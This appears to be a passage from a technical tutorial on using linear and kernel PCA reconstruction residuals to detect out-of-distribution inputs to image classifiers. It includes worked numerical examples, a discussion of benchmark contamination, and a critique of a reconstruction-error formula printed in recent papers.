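# Kernel PCA and nonlinear subspace residuals for detecting novel inputs

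## How a subspace can flag novel inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, or novel, while inputs from the training source are called in-distribution, or familiar. The usual setting is image classification. A network trained to sort photographs into a fixed list of classes will assign one of those classes to any photograph, often with high confidence even when the right class is not on the list. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags novel inputs so that a person can review them or the system can abstain.

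One family of detectors uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The detector fits a flat, low-dimensional subspace to the network's internal representations of familiar inputs, then measures how far a new representation lies from that subspace. Kernel PCA uses a curved subspace instead. It keeps nearly every step of the flat version, and the reason to use it is that the flat version fails in some cases.

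Almost all detectors have the same outer form, and the hard part is finding a good function S to score each input x. The detector accepts x as familiar if S(x) ≥ s and flags it as novel if S(x) < s. The threshold s is usually the value that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is set using only familiar data because, as Huang and Li (2021) point out in *MOS*, nobody can define in advance everything that might turn up.

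### The linear residual

The last layer of a classifier is a linear map that turns a feature vector z, a list of m numbers, into one output per class. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer image network used in most experiments on these methods, m is 2048. The detector is built from the feature vectors z₁, …, z_N that the network produces from its N training images.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the linear method before they modify it. Fitting starts with the mean, μ = (z₁ + … + z_N)/N, and the m × m covariance matrix

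C = (z₁ − μ)(z₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (z_N − μ)(z_N − μ)ᵀ.

Many texts divide C by N, which rescales it but does not affect what follows. C has m perpendicular eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue λ measures how much the training vectors vary along it. The detector stores the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of an m × q matrix U. These columns span the principal subspace.

Practitioners commonly choose q, the number of directions to keep, using the explained variance ratio, (λ₁ + … + λ_q)/(λ₁ + … + λ_m), which is the share of the total variation that the kept directions account for. They set a target ratio and take the smallest q that reaches it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept 256 of ResNet-50's 2048 dimensions, which preserved around 90% of the signal in the training features.

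To score a new feature vector z, subtract the mean to get z − μ. Multiplying by Uᵀ gives its q coordinates within the principal subspace, and multiplying those by U turns them back into a vector with m entries, UUᵀ(z − μ). This is the part of the centred vector that the subspace can reproduce. The length of what remains is the residual, or reconstruction error:

e(z) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(z − μ)‖,

where I is the identity matrix. A larger residual means a more novel input, so the score is S = −e.

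For example, with m = 2, suppose the training vectors are (1,2), (7,2), (4,1) and (4,3). Their mean is (4,2), the centred vectors are (−3,0), (3,0), (0,−1) and (0,1), and C has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The horizontal direction explains 18/20, or 90%, of the variance. With q = 1, the subspace keeps only this direction, and the training vectors have residuals 0, 0, 1 and 1. A new vector (7,6) becomes (3,4) after centring, and its projection onto the subspace is (3,0). This leaves (0,4), a residual of 4, so any threshold near the training residuals flags the input.

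The Pythagorean theorem gives the same residual. The centred vector has length 5 and its projection has length 3, so the residual has length √(25 − 9) = 4. Guan and colleagues write the residual as the length of the centred vector times the sine of its angle to the subspace, which here is 5 × 4/5 = 4. A vector can therefore have a large residual because it points away from the subspace or just because it is long, and this matters a good deal for real features.

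Many detectors use the residual, often with some change or addition. *ViM* (2022) rescales it into an extra classifier output, so the final score also draws on the ordinary class outputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares one subspace for all the training data with a separate subspace for each class. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also starts from the residual, defining its reconstruction error as the energy of a feature vector outside the learned subspace.

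### What the residual assumes

All of this assumes that familiar features lie compactly along the principal components, while novel features, which the network never fitted, may not. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They rely on it even though they fit nothing to training features and instead take their subspace from the weights of the classifier's last layer. Their method can therefore be used when the training data are private.

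*SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in image patches, expresses the assumption as a probabilistic model. Each familiar vector is the mean plus a Gaussian random combination of the kept directions, plus a little Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction. Under this model, the squared residual corresponds to the part of the negative log-likelihood that comes from outside the subspace. The familiar data form a flattened cloud that is densest at the mean, and a point becomes less probable as it moves away from the subspace.

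The method assumes that familiar features fill a flat set and that novel features lie outside it. A novel vector inside the principal subspace has zero residual, however far it is from every training example.

### Four points on a circle

Both halves fail in a small example. Let the training vectors be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and suppose that familiar inputs always fall on the circle of radius 1 through these points. The centre (0,0) and a distant point such as (10,0) are then clearly novel.

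The mean of the four training points is (0,0). Their covariance matrix has 2 in both diagonal places and zeros elsewhere, so the two eigenvalues are equal and PCA has no reason to prefer one direction to another. Take the horizontal one. It explains half the variance. The residuals for every possible number of kept directions are these:

| Vector | None kept | Horizontal kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|
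| (1,0) and (−1,0), familiar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) and (0,−1), familiar | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0), novel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10,0), novel | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With one direction kept, the residual is a point's distance from the horizontal axis. The centre and the distant point (10,0) both have residual 0, lower than the residuals of two training points. A threshold that accepts all four training points also accepts every point within 1 of that axis, an infinitely long strip. With both directions kept, UUᵀ is the identity and every point in the plane has residual 0. With neither kept, the residual is the distance from the mean, which flags the distant point but ranks the centre as the most familiar point.

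The training mean μ has residual 0 for any data set, any q and any choice of kept directions, because z − μ is the zero vector when z = μ. A linear residual therefore cannot flag the centre of a hollow data set such as a circle. The Gaussian model behind the residual also fails there, because its density is highest at the centre, where the circle has no data.

Two dimensions are a harsh setting because no novel vector can lie outside the plane of the circle. If the same circle lay in a plane inside a 2048-dimensional space, a method that kept both of its directions would flag anything sufficiently far from the plane and fail only within it. Whether that is good enough depends on where real novel inputs fall, which a toy example cannot show. Curved shapes are an old test for the nonlinear alternative. The synthetic distributions that accompany Hoffmann's *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*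 (2007) include a spiral, a noisy sine curve and a figure that combines a ring, a line and a square.

### Two measures of detection

FPR95, one of two numbers that papers in this field report, is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means in-distribution, following the convention of *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). A false positive is therefore a novel input that the detector accepts, not a familiar input that it flags as novel.

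Suppose 20 familiar inputs have residuals 1, 2, ..., 20, and five novel inputs have residuals 12.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 30. A threshold at 19 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, which is 95%. It also accepts two of the five novel inputs, those at 12.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input is scored as more familiar than a random novel one. The same example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one familiar and one novel input. The novel input at 12.5 has a larger residual than 12 familiar inputs, the one at 18.5 exceeds 18, and each of the other three exceeds all 20. The detector therefore orders 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 90%. A detector with this AUROC can still accept 40% of novel inputs at the usual threshold.

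*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) puts the AUROC of a perfect detector at 100% and that of a random one at 50%. A random detector has an FPR95 of 95%. A detector can also do worse than chance, as in the circle example with one direction kept, where comparing the two novel points with the four training points and counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 25%.

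### The ImageNet test

Most of the evidence on kernel PCA for this task comes from one benchmark. Its familiar data are ImageNet-1K, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, and its novel inputs come from four other image collections. The classifier is usually a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Huang and Li assembled the four collections because earlier tests used small, low-resolution images with few classes and so overstated how well detectors worked. When they raised the number of ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000, the FPR95 of a common baseline, the classifier's highest class probability, rose from 17.34% to 76.94%.

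The iNaturalist, SUN and Places sets contain 10,000 images each. iNaturalist shows plants from 110 classes. SUN and Places show scenes from 50 classes each, and the SUN classes are nature scenes such as forests and icebergs. Textures has 5,640 images of surface patterns. Papers normally report FPR95 and AUROC for each set and then an unweighted average of the four, so Textures counts as much as the larger sets.

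Huang and Li picked classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, but much overlap remains. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 random images from each of several test sets. Excluding unclear cases, they found an object from an ImageNet class in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. Some of the overlap is in the labels (Places has a hayfield class and ImageNet has hay), and some comes from incidental objects in the images. They did not check SUN, which covers much the same kinds of scene as Places.

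Because 59.5% of the Places images show an ImageNet object, a detector that rejects every truly novel image and accepts 95% of the others would have an FPR95 of about 0.95 × 59.5%, or roughly 57%, on Places. A detector that scores well below that must be rejecting many images that contain objects from the classifier's training classes. Contamination also affects some methods more than others. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated Places images, FPR95 improved by 26.3% for a detector based on distances between feature vectors and by 19.6% for the highest-probability baseline. Differences on iNaturalist are therefore more reliable than differences on Places, and a small gap in the four-set average is weak evidence that one detector is better.

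Even with that allowance, linear PCA on raw ResNet-50 features does badly on this benchmark, with an average FPR95 of 84.41% in Fang and colleagues' 2024 experiments. A flat subspace may be the wrong shape for these features, as it is for the circle, or the cause may be something simpler, such as the lengths of the vectors. A curved subspace also takes far more computation and memory to fit. The linear method needs only a 2048 × 2048 covariance matrix, about 4.2 million numbers, however many training images there are. Standard kernel PCA needs a similarity for every pair of training examples. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which extends the 2024 paper, calls the resulting calculation nearly prohibitive. For ImageNet-1K, the similarity matrix has about 1.64 trillion entries, or about 6.6 terabytes at four bytes each. Does a curved subspace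 detect novel inputs better than a flat one, and can anyone compute it for more than a million training images?

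## Computing the residual with a kernel

The linear residual uses feature vectors only through inner products, because a squared length is a vector's inner product with itself and a projection is an inner product with a direction. Kernel PCA curves the subspace by replacing each inner product with a kernel, a function that gives the inner product between transformed versions of the vectors. Formally, k is a kernel if some mapping φ satisfies k(a,b) = φ(a)ᵀφ(b) for all a and b. The space that φ maps into is the kernel space. Many papers call it the "feature space", which is easy to confuse with the space of the network's own features.

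*Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998), which introduced kernel PCA, gives the mapping φ(a) = (a₁², a₂², √2a₁a₂) for the kernel k(a,b) = (aᵀb)² on vectors with two entries. For a = (1,2) and b = (3,1), the inner product is 5, so the kernel value is 25. The inner product of the mapped vectors, (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), is 9 + 4 + 12, which is also 25.

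On the circle of radius 1, a₁² + a₂² = 1, so every point of the circle maps into a flat plane, the one where the first two entries add up to 1. The centre maps to (0,0,0), about 0.71 away from that plane, and (10,0) maps to (100,0,0), about 70 away. A flat subspace in kernel space can therefore flag both novel points, which no flat subspace of the original plane could do.

Computing φ directly is easy when it has three entries, but the number of entries grows fast. Schölkopf and colleagues calculate that the products of five pixels in a 16 × 16 image span a space of about 10¹⁰ dimensions. The kernel gives the same inner products by raising one 256-term sum to the fifth power.

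The squared kernel works here because it happens to match a circle around the origin. When the shape of the data is unknown, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a,b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²). It equals 1 when a and b coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width parameter γ. Its kernel space has infinitely many dimensions, so φ(a) can't be written out in full. But since k(a,a) = 1, every mapped vector has length 1, and the squared distance between two mapped vectors is 2 − 2k(a,b), which never exceeds 2.

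### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA is ordinary PCA on the mapped training vectors φ(z₁), …, φ(z_N). Schölkopf and colleagues carry it out without computing φ by using the kernel matrix K, the N × N table whose entry in row i and column j is k(z_i, z_j).

PCA needs centred vectors, and here the mean to subtract is the average mapped vector, which is as hard to write down as φ itself. Its inner products are available, though. Write φ̃(a) for φ(a) minus that average, k̄(a) for the average of k(a, z_j) over the training vectors, and K̄ for the average of all the entries of K. Multiplying out φ̃(a)ᵀφ̃(b) gives the centred kernel

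k̃(a,b) = k(a,b) − k̄(a) − k̄(b) + K̄.

Applying this to every pair of training vectors turns K into the centred kernel matrix K̃.

A principal direction w in kernel space is a unit vector that satisfies Cw = λw, where C is now the sum of φ̃(z_j)φ̃(z_j)ᵀ over the training vectors. Multiplying C by any vector produces a weighted sum of the φ̃(z_j), so every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue has the form

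w = a₁φ̃(z₁) + … + a_Nφ̃(z_N).

The unknown is now a list of N weights, a, and not a vector with infinitely many entries. Taking the inner product of both sides of Cw = λw with each φ̃(z_i) gives K̃²a = λK̃a. To find every direction that matters, it is enough to solve

K̃a = λa.

The weights are therefore an eigenvector of the centred kernel matrix, up to a scale factor. The squared length of w is aᵀK̃a = λaᵀa, so w has length 1 only if aᵀa = 1/λ. Eigenvector routines return vectors u of length 1, so the right weights are a = u/√λ. Hoffmann derives the same rule in *Kernel PCA*.

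Let u₁, u₂, … be the unit eigenvectors of K̃, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. To place a new feature vector z, compute the N centred similarities k̃(z_j, z) and stack them in a column, k̃_z. The coordinate of φ̃(z) along the i-th principal direction is then

w_iᵀφ̃(z) = u_iᵀk̃_z / √λ_i.

Nothing here requires iterative optimization. An eigenvalue routine does the fitting, as in linear PCA.

### Hoffmann's novelty score

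Kernel PCA began as a way to extract features for classifiers. Hoffmann adapted it to detect novelty by measuring what the principal components leave out. *Regularized Kernel Algorithms for Support Estimation* credits him with the method and describes successful uses from computer vision to biochemistry. His 2007 article, *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*, measures novelty by the reconstruction error in kernel space. His earlier derivation has two steps.

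Hoffmann (2005), in *Spherical potential*, starts with the squared distance from φ(z) to the average mapped vector. Setting a = b = z in the centred kernel gives

k̃(z,z) = k(z,z) − 2k̄(z) + K̄.

With a Gaussian kernel, k(z,z) is always 1 and K̄ is a constant, so this distance depends only on k̄(z), the average similarity of z to the training vectors. Hoffmann points out that this average is proportional to a standard density estimate, the Parzen window estimator, which places a small bump on each training point and adds them up. Used alone, this part of the score marks an input as novel when few training examples are nearby.

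The second step, which Hoffmann, in *Cylindrical potential*, derives, subtracts the part that the principal subspace can reproduce. The Pythagorean theorem applies in kernel space just as it did to the vector (3,4) in the linear example. The squared residual is the squared length of φ̃(z) minus its squared coordinates along the q kept directions:

e(z)² = k̃(z,z) − (u₁ᵀk̃_z)²/λ₁ − … − (u_qᵀk̃_z)²/λ_q.

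Every quantity on the right comes from kernel values. The residual's length is the square root of e², but both rank inputs in the same order, so a detector can use e² directly.

Scoring one input takes N kernel evaluations, because k̃_z depends on the input's similarity to every training vector. The same N values are used for all q components. The detector must also keep the whole training set in memory. The size of K was already a constraint in 1998, when Schölkopf and colleagues built the matrix using 3,000 training examples from a database of 9,298 handwritten digits "for computational reasons".

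### The circle with a Gaussian kernel

Take the four training points in order around the circle, (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), with γ = 1. Neighbouring points are at squared distance 2 and opposite points at squared distance 4. The kernel values are therefore 1 for a point with itself, e⁻² ≈ 0.1353 for neighbours and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0183 for opposites:

| | (1,0) | (0,1) | (−1,0) | (0,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
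| (1,0) | 1 | 0.1353 | 0.0183 | 0.1353 |
| (0,1) | 0.1353 | 1 | 0.1353 | 0.0183 |
| (−1,0) | 0.0183 | 0.1353 | 1 | 0.1353 |
| (0,−1) | 0.1353 | 0.0183 | 0.1353 | 1 |

Every row and column averages 0.3222, and so does the whole matrix. Centring subtracts the row and column means from each entry and adds back the overall mean, which lowers every entry by 0.3222. The first row of K̃ is 0.6778, −0.1869, −0.3039, −0.1869, and the other rows are cyclic shifts of it.

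The eigenvectors of K̃ are

- u₁ = (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and u₂ = (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, both with eigenvalue 0.9817,
- u₃ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, with eigenvalue 0.7476,
- u₄ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, with eigenvalue 0.

Kernel PCA finds three nonzero eigenvalues for these two-dimensional points, whereas linear PCA could find at most two. We keep the first two directions, which explain 72% of the variance in kernel space. The coordinate along the first is proportional to k(z,(1,0)) − k(z,(−1,0)), so it measures how much more similar z is to the rightmost training point than to the leftmost. The coordinate along the second compares z with the top and bottom points in the same way.

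For the training point (1,0), k̃(z,z) is 0.678. The vector k̃_z is the first row of K̃, so u₁ᵀk̃_z = (0.6778 + 0.3039)/√2 = 0.694. Squaring this and dividing by 0.9817 gives 0.491. The coordinate along the second direction is 0, so the squared residual is 0.678 − 0.491 = 0.187. By symmetry, the other three training points get the same value.

The centre is equally similar to all four training points, with k = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 for each, so k̃(z,z) = 1 − 2 × 0.368 + 0.322 = 0.586. Both coordinates are 0 because the centre is no more similar to the right than to the left, or to the top than to the bottom. Subtracting their squares from k̃(z,z) leaves a squared residual of 0.586.

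At (10,0) every similarity is practically 0; the largest is e⁻⁸¹. Then k̃(z,z) = 1 − 0 + 0.322 = 1.322, and both coordinates are again 0.

| Vector | k̃(z,z) | Part reproduced by the subspace | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four training points, familiar | 0.678 | 0.491 | 0.187 |
| (0,0), novel | 0.586 | 0 | 0.586 |
| (10,0), novel | 1.322 | 0 | 1.322 |

The kernel residual scores both novel points higher than all four training points, for an AUROC of 100%, compared with 25% for the linear residual with one direction kept. The k̃(z,z) column shows that the kernel is not enough without the principal components. By that column alone, the centre would still rank as more familiar than the training points, because it is fairly close to all of them. Subtracting the part that the principal components reproduce reverses that order.

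Four training points sample the circle sparsely, so the points between them also need checking. The squared residual on the circle is largest halfway between two neighbouring training points, at (0.71, 0.71), where k̃(z,z) is 0.733, each squared coordinate is 0.140, and the squared residual is 0.453. Every point of the circle therefore has a squared residual between 0.187 and 0.453, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts the whole circle and rejects the centre. But it also accepts (0.5, 0), halfway to the centre, where the squared residual is 0.363, so with these settings the rejected region inside the circle is too small.

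### Why the score needs no pre-image

In linear PCA, the projection of a feature vector onto the principal subspace is a point in the original space, so one can plot it next to the input and measure the distance between them. In kernel PCA, the projection is a vector in kernel space, a weighted sum of mapped training vectors. It may have no pre-image, which is a point in the original space that φ maps to it.

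In the circle example, no point in the plane maps to the projection of the centre. The centre's coordinates on both principal components are 0, so its projection is the average of the four mapped training vectors. That average has squared length K̄ = 0.322, while every point in the plane maps to a vector of length 1.

Schölkopf and colleagues expected this to be common, because the mapped training vectors can span as many dimensions as there are examples, far more than the input has. It is an obstacle for anyone who wants the reconstruction itself. Removing noise from a picture, for instance, requires producing a cleaned picture rather than a vector in kernel space, so *Kernel PCA and De-noising in feature spaces* (1999) develops ways to find approximate pre-images.

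A novelty detector needs only the distance between φ(z) and its projection. Both are in kernel space, where inner products give distances, so Hoffmann's formula can compute this distance without finding a pre-image. Tamamori's *Source code for pyod.models.kpca*, part of a Python outlier-detection library, does the same. It computes k̃(z,z) minus the squared coordinates and turns off the option that fits a mapping back to the original space.

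### The formula printed by Fang and colleagues

Fang and colleagues arrive at a different formula. In their 2024 paper they present the pre-image problem as an obstacle to computing reconstruction errors with a kernel matrix, and offer their Proposition 2 as a way around it. It gives the error as

‖U_pᵀk_z‖,

where the columns of U_p are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, the ones that PCA discards, and k_z lists the similarities of z to the training vectors. The 2025 extension by Fang and colleagues repeats the formula and calls the result the exact kernel PCA error. Both papers list Hoffmann's 2007 article among their references, but his formula and theirs do not agree. The code that Fang and colleagues released may compute something else, so what follows concerns the formula as printed.

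The method starts from a sound idea. Proposition 1 of the 2024 paper establishes that the residual equals the length of the projection onto the discarded directions, which is true in any space. The problem is the next step, which uses eigenvectors of the kernel matrix as the discarded directions. The 2024 appendix proves only Proposition 1. The 2025 appendix covers the step to the kernel matrix in words, relying on the usual kernel PCA projection.

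To compare the two formulas, split φ̃(z) into its coordinates along all the principal directions with nonzero eigenvalues, of which there are r, and a remainder perpendicular to them all. Call the length of that remainder d(z). It is the distance from φ̃(z) to the span of the centred mapped training vectors. By the Pythagorean theorem,

k̃(z,z) = (u₁ᵀk̃_z)²/λ₁ + … + (u_rᵀk̃_z)²/λ_r + d(z)².

Subtracting the first q terms, as Hoffmann does, leaves

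e(z)² = (u_{q+1}ᵀk̃_z)²/λ_{q+1} + … + (u_rᵀk̃_z)²/λ_r + d(z)².

The square of the printed formula, if one centres the kernel values first, is

(u_{q+1}ᵀk̃_z)² + … + (u_Nᵀk̃_z)².

The printed formula omits the divisions by λ_i, which scale each principal direction to length 1. Without them, every squared coordinate is multiplied by its eigenvalue, so the discarded directions with the least training variance get the least weight. Friguet and Chapel (2016) include the scaling in the projection they print in *Un test statistique pour la détection d'anomalies basé sur l'erreur de reconstruction*. Omitting the scaling also makes the score depend on how many times each example appears in the training set. Entering every training vector twice doesn't change the true residual but multiplies the printed one by √2.

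The term d(z)² is also missing, which is the more serious omission. The printed sum runs to u_N, past the last nonzero eigenvalue, but the extra eigenvectors cannot replace d(z)², because no eigenvector of an N × N kernel matrix can describe a direction outside the span of the training data. Schölkopf and colleagues show that an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the zero vector in kernel space, so it adds nothing to the sum.

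With two directions kept on the circle, the discarded eigenvectors are u₃ and u₄. At the training point (1,0), u₃ᵀk̃_z = 0.7476/2 = 0.374 and u₄ᵀk̃_z = 0, so the printed formula gives 0.374. Dividing 0.374 by √0.7476 gives 0.432, whose square is the correct 0.187. The centre and (10,0) are each equally similar to all the training points, so k̃_z is a column of zeros and the printed formula gives 0 for both.

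| Vector | Residual, Hoffmann's formula | Printed formula, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Four training points, familiar | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| (0,0), novel | 0.766 | 0 |
| (10,0), novel | 1.150 | 0 |

The order is exactly reversed, so the AUROC is 0%. At the two novel points, the entire residual is d(z), which the printed formula omits.

Assuming centring was charitable, since both papers define the kernel matrix and k_z with raw kernel values. With raw values, the novel points still have smaller residuals than the training points. The eigenvalues of the uncentred K are 1.289, 0.982, 0.982 and 0.748, and the largest belongs to the constant vector u₄. Keeping three of the four directions gives a residual of 0.374 at the training points and 0 at both novel points, as before. Keeping two gives either 0.374 or 0.788 at a training point, depending on how the routine breaks the tie between the two equal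 eigenvalues, and still 0 at both novel points.

The uncentred version also has a weakness that does not depend on the circle's symmetry. A projection cannot be longer than the vector it comes from, so the printed score is at most ‖k_z‖. An input that resembles no training example has similarities near 0, so its score is also near 0 and the detector rates it as highly familiar. Scaling feature vectors to unit length beforehand, as Fang and colleagues do, reduces the problem. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so their similarity cannot fall below exp(−4γ), and the severity of the problem then depends on γ.

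The damage is smaller with the cosine kernel. This kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors after each is scaled to unit length, and its kernel space has only m dimensions. If the training vectors span all of them, d(z) is 0 for every input and only the scaling (and any missing centring) is wrong. With a Gaussian kernel, the space has infinitely many dimensions, so a finite training set cannot span it, and d(z) is positive for any input that differs from every training vector.

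Friguet and Chapel's experiments suggest that d(z), the term the printed formula leaves out, can be a good detector by itself. They kept every component, so the residual was 0 at each training point and, for any other input, was just its distance from the span of the mapped training vectors, which they did not centre. This distance is essentially d(z). They took one class of a data set as familiar, drew training samples from it and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. On handwritten digits with 500 training examples, the distance reached an AUROC of 98.73%, against 97.80% for a method based on nearest neighbours and 95.96% for a one-class support vector machine. The experiments used small, classical data sets, not network features.

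### Two experiments that rest on the formula

Fang and colleagues use Proposition 2 in two comparisons. The 2024 paper compares the kernel-matrix version with a version that uses explicit mappings, which computes a finite list of mapped entries for each input and then runs ordinary PCA on the lists. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To keep the kernel matrix manageable, they drew 5,000 random training images, and 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and the novel sets. They varied the share of variance that the kernel-matrix version kept and plotted its average FPR95 alongside the explicit version's best result. The kernel-matrix version detected novel inputs less well with both the cosine and the cosine-Gaussian kernel, and they concluded that explicit mappings are more effective and need less computation.

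The conclusion about computation holds whichever formula one uses, because any kernel-matrix method has to decompose an N × N matrix and compare each new input with all N training examples. But the conclusion about detection does not follow, because the explicit mapping for the cosine kernel, which divides the vector by its length, is exact. PCA on the covariance matrix and PCA on the centred kernel matrix therefore give the same residual, so with the same images and the same q they must give the same FPR95 up to rounding. Any gap between them must have another cause, and the printed formula is an obvious candidate.

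For the cosine-Gaussian kernel, the explicit mapping approximates the kernel with random cosine functions, while the kernel matrix is exact. Elsewhere in the same paper, Fang and colleagues find that detection improves as they add random functions, and they attribute this to a closer match with the Gaussian kernel. If they are right, the exact kernel should do at least about as well as the approximation, but it did worse in this comparison. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiment shows that this formula makes a poorer detector than the true residual, not that computing kernel PCA from a kernel matrix hurts detection.

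The 2025 paper uses the formula to measure approximation error. Fang and colleagues plot the gap between the "exact" residuals and those from two approximations, random Fourier features and the Nyström method, on familiar and novel data. They report a marginal gap for both, with the Nyström method converging better.

Such a marginal gap on novel data would be surprising if the reference values came from the formula as printed. As the number of random features grows, the residual computed from them approaches Hoffmann's value, which is 0.766 at the centre of the circle, where the printed formula gives 0. The printed score also grows with the size of the training set, while the approximate residuals do not. The code may well compute a corrected version, but if it does not, the figure compares the approximations with the wrong values. The Nyström method's advantage would then be suspect too.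 That method represents each input only through its similarities to selected training examples and also loses whatever lies outside their span, so it could look closer to the reference partly because both have the same omission.

Even with a correct reference, a small approximation error would not show that a detector works well, and Fang and colleagues say that approximation quality is not their focus. Repeating both comparisons with Hoffmann's formula would take little compute. An ordinary laptop can decompose a kernel matrix for 5,000 images, which has 25 million entries and takes up 200 megabytes at eight bytes per entry.

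## How kernel width and the number of components change the score

Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel has two settings, the width parameter γ and the number of kept components q. Extreme values of either turn the residual into another familiar detector, which helps predict the effect of a given setting.

### No components: a density estimate

With q = 0, the squared residual is 1 − 2k̄(z) + K̄, where k̄(z) is proportional to the Parzen density estimate. In m dimensions a Gaussian bump has total mass 1 if its height is (γ/π)^(m/2), so the estimated density is

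p(z) = (γ/π)^(m/2) k̄(z).

The squared residual is therefore 1 + K̄ − 2(π/γ)^(m/2) p(z), and the most novel inputs are exactly those with the lowest estimated density.

On the circle at γ = 1, the density estimate wrongly rates the centre as more familiar than the training points. Keeping two components corrects this error, but so does a narrower kernel. The average similarity is e^(−γ) at the centre and ((1 + e^(−2γ))/2)² at a training point, and the second is larger once γ exceeds about 1.22. At γ = 2, the density estimate is higher everywhere on the circle than at the centre. A fair comparison of the two scores should therefore use the best width for each.

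### Very wide and very narrow kernels

For small γ, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − γ‖a − b‖², which equals 1 − γ‖a‖² − γ‖b‖² + 2γaᵀb. Centring removes every term that depends on only one of the two vectors and leaves

k̃(a,b) ≈ 2γ(a − μ)ᵀ(b − μ).

This is the inner product that linear PCA uses, multiplied by 2γ. As γ goes to 0, the squared kernel residual therefore tends to 2γ times the squared linear residual, and the two detectors rank inputs identically. In the first linear example, the vector (7,6) had a residual of 4. With γ = 0.001 and one component, its squared kernel residual is 0.0319, close to the predicted 2 × 0.001 × 16 = 0.032.

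When the linear residual is zero everywhere, as it is for the circle with q = 2, the limit cannot rank inputs, so the ranking depends on terms of size γ². For the four training points, a point at distance r from the centre has a squared residual of about γ²(3r⁴ − 4r² + 2), which is γ² on the circle and 2γ² at the centre. If the training vectors fill the circle evenly and q = 4, the expression becomes 2γ²(r² − 1)², which is zero on the circle and positive everywhere else. With a very wide kernel, then, the first components fit a flat subspace and any further components fit quadratic curves.

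As γ grows, the similarity between distinct training vectors approaches zero and K approaches the identity matrix. The centred matrix then has N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1, so every principal direction has the same variance and q components explain only q/(N − 1) of the total. A new input also has no similarity to any training vector, so its k̃_z is a column of zeros and its squared residual is 1 + 1/N wherever it lies. Unseen familiar inputs and novel inputs therefore get the same score, and the AUROC is 50%.

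Shortly before that limit, the closest training vector dominates k̄(z), so the score ranks inputs by distance to their nearest neighbour. Rounding eventually destroys this ranking, because double-precision arithmetic loses a similarity below about 10⁻¹⁶ when adding it to a number near 1. Similarities fall below that level once γ times the squared distance exceeds about 37.

### Every component: a Gaussian process

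Suppose now that the detector keeps every component and skips the centring, as Friguet and Chapel did. The projection of φ(z) onto the span of the mapped training vectors is a weighted sum of those vectors with weights K⁻¹k_z, and its squared length is k_zᵀK⁻¹k_z. The squared residual is therefore

e(z)² = 1 − k_zᵀK⁻¹k_z.

The same expression appears in Gaussian process regression, which models an unknown function by treating its values at any set of points as jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the kernel. If the function is observed without noise at the training vectors, the variance of its value at z is 1 − k_zᵀK⁻¹k_z, regardless of the observed values. A detector that flags inputs where this variance is high is therefore a kernel PCA detector with every component kept. If the observations have noise of variance s, K + sI replaces K in the formula.

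### When a zero residual marks exactly the data

The all-component residual is 0 at every training vector. Ideally, as the training set grows, it becomes 0 throughout the region that familiar inputs occupy and nowhere else. *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo, 2012) works out when this happens.

Each vector w in kernel space defines a function f(x) = wᵀφ(x). De Vito and colleagues say that a kernel separates a set C if, for every point x outside C, one of these functions is zero throughout C but not at x. They prove that the zero-residual points are exactly C if and only if the kernel separates C. If the zero-residual points are exactly C, then any x outside C has a nonzero residual vector. This vector is perpendicular to every mapped point of C, so its function is zero on C, and the function's value at x is the squared residual. Conversely, if the kernel separates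 C, then for any x outside C some vector is perpendicular to the span of C's mapped points but not to φ(x), so φ(x) lies partly outside that span and x has a nonzero residual.

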